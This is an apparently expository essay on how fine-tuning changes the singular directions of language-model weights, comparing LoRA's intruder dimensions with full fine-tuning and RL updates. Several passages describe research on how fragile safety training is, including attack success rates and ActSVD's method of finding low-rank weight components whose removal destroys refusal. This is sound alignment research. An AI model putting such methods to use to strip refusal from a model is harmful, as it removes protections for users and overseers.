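# Which singular directions fine-tuning changes, and how far safety behaviour depends on low-rank parts of the weights

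## Weight matrices, singular directions and the two ways of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to teach a model a task such as mathematics or coding, and to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, so nobody can understand the change by looking at them one at a time. Linear algebra gives a shorter description by turning each table of weights into a list of directions, each with a strength. Researchers can then compare the lists from before and after fine-tuning.

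Researchers have studied these changes for two reasons. Some want to know whether different methods of fine-tuning change a model in the same way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that takes little compute, often leaves a model with intruder dimensions, which are strong singular directions that resemble none of the original ones. Others want to know why refusal is so easy to destroy. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that further fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour even when the new training data are harmless. If refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, that might explain it.

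### A weight matrix as a map

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. Each word or piece of a word is represented inside a layer by a vector (a list of numbers). The layer multiplies this vector x by a matrix of weights W and passes on the result, h = Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count six such matrices per layer in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method of that name. Four are in the attention module, which moves information between words: the query, key, value and output matrices W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o. The other two are in a small network that processes each word separately.

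In a model with about seven billion weights, the vectors commonly have 4,096 entries, so a square attention matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The map is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. The model also applies nonlinear operations between the matrices, so an analysis of one matrix never describes the whole model.

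### The singular value decomposition, by hand

Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors called input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors called output directions. Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. Wx is the sum of the output directions, each multiplied by its singular value and by the component of x along the matching input direction. The leading singular directions are those with the largest singular values.

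If the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). WᵀW stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 45 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 5, without changing the direction of either. So the input directions of W are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and its singular values are the square roots of those factors, σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. W maps v₁ to (3, 9)/√2, which is σ₁ times the unit vector u₁ = (1, 3)/√10. It maps v₂ to σ₂ times the unit vector u₂ = (3, −1)/√10.

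The decomposition also expresses W as a sum of matrices, in this case σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Each of these matrices has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on one line. The rank of W is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is two.

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the example matrix, this is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50. The squared singular values also add up to 50, and the leading direction contributes 45 of that, or 90%. Keeping only the leading piece therefore loses little, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to W in this norm. The University of Wisconsin lecture notes *Matrix norms and singular value decomposition* give the general rule that the top k pieces together form the best rank-k approximation.

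Two properties of the SVD affect comparisons between matrices. Flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves W unchanged, so only the absolute value of the similarity between two directions is meaningful. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change to the matrix can rotate their directions a long way within the plane they span but hardly move the plane itself, so a comparison of single directions would show a much larger change than a comparison of planes.

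### Cosine similarity in thousands of dimensions

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 1/64 (0.016) for d = 4,096. Lecture slides from UMass give an upper bound of 2e^(−ε²d/6) on the chance that the cosine has an absolute value of ε or more. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.2%.

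A vector can have a low cosine with every member of a complete basis, meaning a set of perpendicular directions that together span the whole space. The squares of its cosines with the basis members must add up to one. In a plane, only two members share that total, so at least one cosine is 0.71 or more. With 4,096 members, an even split makes each cosine 0.016. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* because their definition of an intruder dimension depends on it. A random vector's best match would be slightly higher than the even split, at roughly 0.06. So a direction that resembles none of the pre-trained ones is still a mixture of them, with only a small contribution from each.

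### Projection and subspace overlap

Researchers often study a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a group of directions. If the k columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. Px is the part of x inside the subspace, and (I − P)x is the part perpendicular to it, where I is the identity matrix. For the single direction u₁ from the example, P has rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and PW equals the leading piece σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

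Projection also measures how much of one matrix lies in a subspace derived from another. Ponkshe and colleagues compute the share of a matrix M's squared norm that remains after projection, ‖PM‖²_F / ‖M‖²_F, and call it the energy-kept ratio. A random 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would keep 2.4% on average, so a ratio near that is not evidence that the two matrices are related.

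For two subspaces, let Q and R hold perpendicular unit vectors that span them, k₁ in Q and k₂ in R. Their subspace overlap is

‖QᵀR‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂).

Each entry of QᵀR is the cosine between a column of Q and a column of R. The score is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Hu and colleagues use this score, as do Ponkshe and colleagues, who call it mode subspace overlap.

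The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. The numerator sums k₁k₂ of these, so it averages k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives a chance level of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space therefore score 100/4,096 ≈ 0.024 on average. With 10 directions on one side and 1,000 on the other, the chance level rises to 0.24, so an overlap of 0.24 would not be evidence that the two subspaces are related.

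### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If W₀ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the update is ΔW = W − W₀. Only the dimensions of the matrix limit the rank of ΔW.

LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, so the update has rank at most r. At r = 16, each thin matrix has 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of 16,777,216, or one in 128. This mostly saves memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the usual optimisers keep running averages of the gradient and of its square for every trained weight, and LoRA needs these only for A and B. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes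 to 350 gigabytes. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as before.

LoRA training starts with random Gaussian numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins with its pre-trained weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues work out how this start affects the first step of plain gradient descent, which differs from the first step of full fine-tuning even on identical data. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and η is the learning rate, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, the gradient for A contains B as a factor, so A does not change, while B becomes −η(α/r)GAᵀ. The resulting update to the matrix is −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. Because AᵀA has rank r, this update discards whatever G would have done to inputs outside r randomly chosen directions.

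The factor α/r sets the scale of the update. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and did not tune it, reasoning that tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. Another common choice, α = 2r, makes the factor 2 at every rank. The two conventions can give very different factors at high rank. With α fixed at 8, for example, the factor at r = 64 is 1/8 instead of 2. Two LoRA runs with the same rank may therefore not be comparable if they set α differently.

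Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change to its weights, and their results on GPT-3 fit this. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, LoRA on the query and value matrices reached 73.4% accuracy at r = 1 and 73.5% at r = 64. They did not expect such a small r to work for every task, and gave a task in a language absent from pre-training as a likely exception. Their results also don't show that full fine-tuning would find a rank-one update, even where one is enough for the task.

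### Safety training, refusal and attack success rate

Safety training is a later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers commonly measure its effect by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a model 100 harmful instructions and count an attack as successful if the response contains no typical refusal phrases. They test the model under normal use, with an adversarial string at the end of the prompt, and with manipulated sampling of the answers, so one model can have three quite different rates. Phrase matching is crude because it also counts a garbled, useless answer as a success. Ponkshe and colleagues instead have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade each response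 for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

Refusal is also hard to isolate from a model's utility, its performance on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse a request for instructions on committing fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful and write a suitable answer. Much of that is general ability, so some of the weights used for refusal are likely to be used for other tasks too.

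### Directions of W, of ΔW and of WX

The literature applies the SVD to three different objects, and the phrase "the top singular directions" can refer to any of them.

The singular directions of W show what the matrix amplifies most, whatever the input. Comparing the directions of W₀ with those of the fine-tuned matrix shows how much of the pre-trained structure is still recognisable, but not what any direction is for. Studies also differ in which directions they examine. Shuttleworth and colleagues count intruder dimensions among the output directions, while Hu and colleagues compared LoRA runs by the input directions of A.

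The directions of ΔW show where training made its largest changes, but these changes may not be visible in the finished matrix. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the top left entry of the example, so that the rows become (3.5, 0) and (4, 5). The update has a single input direction, (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from both v₁ and v₂. The leading input direction of the new matrix is just over two degrees from v₁. It would therefore be correct to report a new direction after examining only ΔW, and also correct to report almost no change after comparing the matrices before and after fine-tuning.

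Hu and colleagues measured how strongly W_q already acted along the directions of its own update. In one layer of GPT-3, the part of W_q along the four directions of a rank-4 update had a Frobenius norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for the four leading directions of W_q. The update itself had a norm of 6.91, over twenty times the 0.32. They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model already has but does not emphasise. The small overlap between the update's top four directions and the leading tenth of the directions of W_q supports this conclusion. It barely exceeded 0.2, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance.

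An update also depends on its starting point. Ponkshe and colleagues separate the update that turns a base model into its aligned version, which includes the safety training, from the update that later fine-tuning makes to the aligned model. Only the first could show where safety training changed the weights.

To find the directions of WX, a researcher runs chosen prompts through the model, collects a layer's input vectors as the columns of X, and takes the SVD of the outputs. The leading directions are those along which the outputs are largest for those prompts, and they can reverse the order of W's own directions. If the inputs in the example were v₁ and ten times v₂, the outputs would have length 6.7 along u₁ and 22.4 along u₂, so the weaker direction of W would come first. Wei and colleagues use this method, which they call ActSVD, with harmful requests and the model's refusals. Each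 output direction u gives a rank-one component uuᵀW of the weights, and they look for safety-critical ranks, which are components whose removal damages refusal much more than utility. The SVD of WX can therefore link weights to a behaviour, which the other two SVDs cannot do by themselves. It does not show whether those directions came from safety training or pre-training, and different prompts would give different directions.

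## Measured spectra: LoRA adds leading directions that full fine-tuning does not

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the matrices differently, even in models that do equally well on the task. Full fine-tuning left the leading output directions nearly unchanged and mostly in the same order, while LoRA often added intruder dimensions, which are leading directions not close to any of the original ones.

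### How to count intruder dimensions

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the output directions of the pre-trained matrix W₀, and let yⱼ be the output direction of the fine-tuned matrix with the j-th largest singular value. Then yⱼ is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε,

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The formula in Shuttleworth and colleagues lacks the absolute value, which the test needs because the signs are arbitrary. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, include it when they repeat the measurement on newer models.

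The count for a whole model takes five steps:

1. Compute the SVD of W₀ and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k output directions of the fine-tuned matrix that have the largest singular values.
3. Compute the cosine of each one with every output direction of W₀, and keep the largest absolute value.
4. Count the direction if that value is below ε.
5. Do the same for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

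Suppose LoRA gives a matrix one strong new singular direction, which ranks third by singular value. In a grid of cosines between the top ten directions before training (rows) and after it (columns), the first two old directions match the first two new ones, the third column is blank, and the old third direction matches the new fourth. Shuttleworth and colleagues found such blank columns and shifts in models trained with LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave an almost unbroken diagonal, and the matching directions also had similar singular values.

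The threshold ε sets how different a direction must be from the pre-trained ones to count as an intruder. At ε = 0.5, it must be more than 60 degrees from every pre-trained direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would easily qualify, because its highest cosine similarity to any pre-trained direction is roughly 0.06. Xie and Alanwar found that few directions qualify when ε is below about 0.15, so most intruders resemble some pre-trained direction more than a random vector would.

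A direction can also pass the test when it is only a mixture of pre-trained directions. An equal mixture of m pre-trained directions has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them, which is 0.45 for m = 5. Fine-tuning could therefore produce an "intruder" at ε = 0.5 by rotating five pre-trained directions within the space they span. Such rotations are most likely where singular values are nearly equal. This is one reason to look only at the strongest directions, where the gaps between singular values are usually wider. The main results use k = 10, about 0.25% of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

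### Results on RoBERTa and LLaMA

The smaller model Shuttleworth and colleagues studied was RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million weights that processes text but does not generate it. They fine-tuned it separately on six classification tasks: sentiment, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), duplicate questions, fact verification and two tests of common sense. They applied LoRA to every linear layer except the embedding, at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 with α = 2r.

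For the larger models, they used checkpoints that others had released. Dan Biderman and colleagues had trained LLaMA2-7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at several ranks. The chat models were four versions of LLaMA-7B trained on the Alpaca instruction data. Two used full fine-tuning, one used LoRA at r = 16, and one used QLoRA at r = 64. QLoRA stores the frozen weights at low precision.

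With k = 10, LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. A version trained on mathematics at r = 2,048, half the width of its square matrices, had none, and its curve closely resembled that of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa consistently had intruders up to r = 16, even at low values of ε, but few or none at r = 64. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one in the top ten, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that the low rank of the update helps cause intruders. They tested no LLaMA2 models between r = 256 and r = 2,048, so the rank at which intruders disappear in LLaMA2 is unknown.

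The contrast is weaker outside the top ten. At ε = 0.5, LoRA usually had more intruders than full fine-tuning as k increased. But on some classification tasks, full fine-tuning had more than LoRA at r = 1 once the count included the weakest fifth of the directions. In LLaMA2-7B trained on code, the two methods had very similar distributions of intruders across the matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that this is because code is so different from ordinary text. Full fine-tuning can introduce directions with no close match in W₀, though rarely among the strongest.

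### Whether the two methods performed equally well

A difference in spectra would be less interesting if LoRA and full fine-tuning had not learned the task about equally well. For RoBERTa, their accuracies are close. On the entailment task MNLI, full fine-tuning reached 87.5%, and LoRA reached between 86.8% and 87.4% depending on the rank. The widest gap was on WinoGrande, one of the common-sense tests, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and LoRA at r = 64 scored 62.1%.

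*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) also reports scores for RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. RoBERTa-base averaged 86.7 with LoRA and 85.2 with full fine-tuning, and the larger RoBERTa averaged 88.2 and 88.1. The full fine-tuning scores come from earlier papers, and most of the gap for the base model comes from one task, so I would not read this as an advantage for LoRA. The scores do support the view that LoRA can perform about as well as full fine-tuning on classification.

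The evidence on harder tasks is more mixed. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite some studies in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction following and chat, and others in which it did worse on code and long-form writing. Biderman's group, which trained the LLaMA2-7B models, was among those that found LoRA did worse on code. The tables of matched accuracies cover only RoBERTa, so the two methods may have learned different amounts in the LLaMA2 comparison.

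This probably does not explain the intruders, though it does make the size of the difference harder to interpret. Intruders grow as training goes on, so a LoRA model that had learned less than its fully fine-tuned counterpart should, if anything, have fewer of them.

In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) consider existing comparisons between LoRA variants and full fine-tuning inconclusive. They tested eleven fine-tuning methods across ten pre-trained models and fourteen datasets, and found that the outcome depends on the model and the data. In one example, an image classifier, full fine-tuning had the worst test accuracy of the methods they compared. LoRA therefore needs to be checked against full fine-tuning for each model and task.

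### Growth during training, data, seeds and variants

Shuttleworth and colleagues tracked individual intruder dimensions through training and found that their singular values rose gradually. As this happened, the dimensions moved up the ranking by singular value and kept rotating.

At r = 8, RoBERTa acquired more intruders when it trained on larger portions of MNLI, until the number levelled off. At r = 1, the number was about the same for every portion, perhaps because a rank-one update can change so little. Training ran for up to five epochs (passes through the data), so a larger portion generally also meant more training steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

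The random starting values in A had almost no effect on the number of intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with five random seeds and got nearly the same count each time. Xie and Alanwar saw similar stability in Mamba-2.8b, a language model without an attention module. Across three seeds, 45%, 45% and 44% of its adapted matrices had an intruder.

Training both factors of the LoRA update seems to contribute to intruder directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A as a random matrix with all singular values equal to one and trained only B, RoBERTa had far fewer high-ranking intruders. Their explanation is that multiplying two matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values. For example, if each factor is twice as strong along one direction as along another, and these directions line up between the factors, the product is four times as strong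 along the first direction as along the second.

They also tried four variants of LoRA on MNLI, using the default settings for each:

- AdaLoRA gives some matrices a higher rank than others.
- LoRA+ trains A and B at different learning rates.
- PiSSA starts A and B from the leading singular directions of the pre-trained matrix.
- VeRA uses fixed random matrices and trains only the vectors that scale their outputs.

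All four variants produced intruders, though the versions with r = 64 tended to have very few. The curve for LoRA+ was almost identical to that of ordinary LoRA at r = 1. PiSSA had many intruders, which Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute to the way it directly changes the pre-trained directions. These results show that intruders are not limited to the original method, but one task and one set of default settings are not enough to rank the variants.

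Xie and Alanwar also test two more variants, both at r = 64. DoRA, which trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, hardly changed the result. In Mistral-7B, 64% of the matrices had an intruder with DoRA and 66% with ordinary LoRA. The scale of the update evidently has a large effect, because rsLoRA, which scales it by α/√r instead of α/r, raised the share to 96% in Mistral-7B and from about 1% to 66% in Qwen2.5-7B.

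### Newer models

RoBERTa and the LLaMA models are old by the standards of 2026. Xie and Alanwar repeated the count on more recent ones with ε = 0.5 and k = 10, but reported a different total. They give the share of weight matrices with at least one intruder, so a matrix with ten counts the same as a matrix with one. They set α = 2r, trained for 1,000 steps, and kept the learning rate at 0.0002 for every rank unless they were testing its effect. Some of their results after fine-tuning on mathematics were:

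| Model | Matrices with an intruder, r = 16 | Matrices with an intruder, r = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 56% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 66% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 11% | 38% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 8% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0% | 0% |

Intruders appear in newer models, including models without attention, but they are far more common in some models than in others, and several have almost none under this recipe. The results from Mistral alone would suggest that LoRA nearly always creates intruders, and those from Qwen alone that it rarely does. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share also varied with the training data. At r = 256 it was 91% after mathematics, 79% after code, 68% after chat and 61% after summarisation.

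Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as with LoRA. After full fine-tuning, only 0.5% of the Qwen matrices and none of the Llama matrices had an intruder, which agrees with the earlier finding. With LoRA at r = 256, the shares were between 8% and 17% in the main experiments. At ranks up to 128, however, only about 1% of the Qwen matrices had an intruder with LoRA, so the two methods were hard to tell apart on this measure. Xie and Alanwar describe the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs as matched in task performance, but give no task scores for the fully fine-tuned models.

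The two studies seem to disagree about rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high rank. In the other study, the share of Mistral-7B-v0.3 matrices with at least one intruder rose steadily with rank, from 49% at r = 8 to 66% at r = 64 and 91% at r = 256. The disagreement could partly come from what they counted, because the total number of intruders can fall while more matrices have one, if each has fewer of them.

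The learning rate is another likely reason. In the RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues held the product of α and the learning rate constant. Since α was 2r, the learning rate at r = 64 was 1/64 of the rate at r = 1. Lower learning rates produce fewer intruders. In Mistral at r = 256, cutting the rate to an eighth left no intruders in any matrix. The RoBERTa results therefore don't isolate the effect of rank. I can't say whether the same applies to the LLaMA2 model at r = 2,048, a higher rank than any Xie and Alanwar tested.

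Neither study measured refusal, and the dense models that Xie and Alanwar tested have at most 14 billion weights. The counts show what LoRA can do to a weight matrix, but they are not direct evidence about safety training.

### The number of intruders and the size of the update

Counting new directions also doesn't measure how much of the update they carry. Wang and colleagues examined this in the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-large, using a different definition of an intruder. They define S₀ as the span of the leading output directions of W₀ that together hold a chosen share of W₀'s squared norm. A unit vector in the span of the fine-tuned output directions is an intruder if less than a fraction ε of its squared length lies in S₀.

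They cut off the weakest directions because the directions of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so no vector could lie outside them. In the three models they checked, roughly the top two-thirds of the directions held more than 99% of the squared norm. If S₀ contains two-thirds of the directions, a random vector has about two-thirds of its squared length inside S₀. Such a vector would easily count as an intruder under Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition but not under this one at any small ε, so the two definitions' counts are not comparable.

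Wang and colleagues chose their definition because they object to cosine similarity, which can be low even when the network has lost nothing. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its outputs the same but changes the singular directions of its matrices. In their example, swapping the rows of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives a best cosine of only 0.74 between the old and new output directions.

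I don't find this a strong objection in practice. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and changes them in small steps, so it is unlikely to swap units. Their own definition also has the same problem once S₀ leaves out some directions. In the example, the leading direction holds 99.6% of the squared norm, so a 99% cut-off would keep only that direction, which the swap turns by 42 degrees.

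LoRA introduced intruders on all six GLUE tasks. It introduced more on RTE, STS-B and MRPC, probably because training for these three started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. On RTE and MRPC, the two tasks examined layer by layer, intruders were most common in the middle and later layers.

Wang and colleagues then split each update into PΔW, the part inside S₀, and (I − P)ΔW, the part outside, where P projects onto S₀. The inside part was larger throughout, but the outside part was substantial and grew in the later layers, especially in the query matrices. Its size did not closely follow the number of intruders. Some layers had a moderate number of intruders but a large part of the update outside S₀, and others had the reverse.

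This matters if intruders are supposed to explain forgetting. Wang and colleagues analyse a linear model with squared error, in which W₀ is the best fit to the pre-training data. An update ΔW then raises the pre-training loss by

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = tr(PΔW C (PΔW)ᵀ) + tr((I − P)ΔW C ((I − P)ΔW)ᵀ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the pre-training inputs and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Neither term can be negative. The number of intruders does not appear in the formula, so a single strong one could do more damage than several weak ones. The part inside S₀ also raises the loss, and it was the larger part of the updates they measured, so even in this simple model intruders need not account for most of the forgetting. They do seem to account for some of it. When Wang and colleagues projected LoRA updates onto S₀ and so removed the outside part, models that had become worse at other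 tasks often recovered some of their performance.

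## Measured spectra: what full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

Since full fine-tuning adds almost no intruder dimensions, it must mostly change the existing leading directions. It could rescale them by changing their singular values, or rotate them. Four recent studies measured both effects in models after post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. These include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Much of the RL evidence concerns RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding.

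### Nearly uniform scaling of singular values

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared four base models with two fine-tuned versions of each. One was the instruction-tuned version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled, which means trained on long worked solutions written by a much larger model. For each matrix, they divided every singular value after fine-tuning by the value of the same rank before it. Over the leading 90% of singular values, this ratio was almost constant, so

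Σ_post ≈ αΣ_base.

The average ratios were:

| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Attention output matrix W_O | Other six matrix types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct | 0.90 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
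| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 1.40 | 0.99 |

In the two larger instruction-tuned models, α is so close to 1 that fine-tuning hardly scaled the singular values. Meta's training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which included teaching it to refuse harmful requests, left its singular values on average within 0.5% of the base model's.

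The distilled models don't fit a single factor, because W_O grew by 36% to 41% while the other matrices stayed about the same or shrank slightly. He and Cao compare α to a temperature, a setting that makes a probability distribution sharper or flatter. The comparison works for the query and key matrices, whose product determines how strongly each word attends to the others. If both matrices shrink to 90% of their original size, the attention scores shrink to about 81%. But W_O acts after the attention scores are computed, so it can only affect scores in later layers, and only indirectly.

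To test whether the small departures from uniform scaling matter, He and Cao replaced each fine-tuned model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded factor for each matrix type. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. The distilled version's score rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K and from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH-500. Part of that gain may come from shorter answers, since the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

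As a control, He and Cao used the singular values of another base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy fell to zero. Those values are about a third smaller on average, and the control used the same factors without correcting for this. The drop could therefore come from the wrong overall scale rather than the wrong relative sizes.

### Small spectral changes in large updates

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured a wider range of models, with 12 training pipelines and between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. They report the size of each update as ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F. To compare the singular values before and after, they put each set into a vector, from largest to smallest, and took the cosine between the two vectors. They also report the largest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the leading one. Some of their results were:

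| Starting model and training | Relative size of update | Cosine of singular values | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 0.290 | 0.99993 | 8.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SFT | 0.248 | 0.99998 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distillation | 0.192 | 0.99998 | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 0.038 | 1.00000 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, RL | 0.002 | 1.00000 | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL without SFT | 0.001 | 1.00000 | 0.01% |

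So even an update with 29% of the norm of the original weights left the cosine above 0.9999. However, the cosine can stay high even when the singular values change substantially. Multiplying every singular value by 0.9 leaves it at exactly 1, so it can't detect the scaling He and Cao found. It also depends mostly on the largest values. In the two-by-two matrix with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, halving the second one would lower the cosine only to 0.988.

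The large singular values dominate the cosine as a group. Qi and colleagues warn that the leading value dominates it, but their other measurements suggest that this is too strong for a typical matrix. They report that the stable rank (a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared leading singular value) averaged between 110 and 184 in the pre-trained models, so the leading value usually contributes less than 1% of the squared norm.

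The largest change is a stricter measure, and Qi and colleagues' values for it agree well with He and Cao's results. Both studies include the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If every singular value changed by the factor He and Cao report for its matrix type, the largest change would average 7.8% across the seven types, with a standard deviation of 11.3%. Qi and colleagues measured an average of 7.9% and a standard deviation of 11.5%. Most of the average comes from W_O.

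### Why a tiny update can rotate a singular direction

Singular directions can turn a lot even when the singular values barely change. Suppose W₀ has rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds 0.01 to both zeros. The update has 1% of the norm of W₀. The singular values change from 1.01 and 1 to about 1.016 and 0.994, but the singular directions turn by 32 degrees. If the singular values had been 6.71 and 2.24, the same update would have turned the directions by about 0.1 degrees. The angle depends on the size of the update compared with the gap between the singular values.

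Wedin's theorem turns this into a bound. Let γ_k = σ_k − σ_{k+1} be the gap after the k-th singular value of W₀, and let ‖ΔW‖₂ be the largest singular value of the update. If the update is smaller than the gap, the largest angle θ between the span of the top k directions before and after satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (γ_k − ‖ΔW‖₂).

In the first example, the update and the gap are both 0.01, so the theorem gives no bound.

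*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a simpler bound, ‖ΔW‖₂/γ_k, to argue that RL preserves a model's main directions. This bound does not always hold. If training changes the rows of W₀ from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1.51, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.49), the bound is 0.50, but the sine of the actual angle is 0.67. The difference between the simpler bound and the full one is negligible when the update is much smaller than the gap.

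A bigger problem is that the gaps between singular values in real matrices are small. When Xie and Alanwar tried Wedin's bound on language models, it was informative in none of their 9,840 layer scans. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values between zero and σ₁, so the average gap is about σ₁/4,096. An update whose largest singular value is only 0.1% of σ₁ is about four times that gap. The theorem therefore can't explain why fine-tuned models keep recognisable directions. It doesn't show that the directions rotate either, since it only sets an upper limit on rotation.

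Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the top ten output directions mostly kept their identity and order under full fine-tuning. When He and Cao compared whole sets of directions, each new direction was mostly similar to the old direction of the same or nearly the same rank. Leading directions should be the most likely to stay recognisable, because their singular values are usually further apart, while directions whose singular values are close together should be the most likely to mix. Whatever the gaps, Weyl's inequality guarantees that no singular value changes by more than ‖ΔW‖₂.

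### Input and output directions that rotate together

He and Cao also found that a matrix's input and output directions rotate in nearly the same way. They computed Q₁ = U_baseᵀU_post and Q₂ = V_baseᵀV_post, whose entries are the cosines between old and new directions. The absolute values of the two matrices were almost identical. They also divided the Frobenius norm of Q₁ᵀQ₂ − I by the number of directions, n, and the fine-tuned models consistently scored well below another base model with the same architecture. This comparison matters because a low score alone doesn't show that the rotations match. Two unrelated random rotations would score about √(2/n), or 0.036 for n = 1,536.

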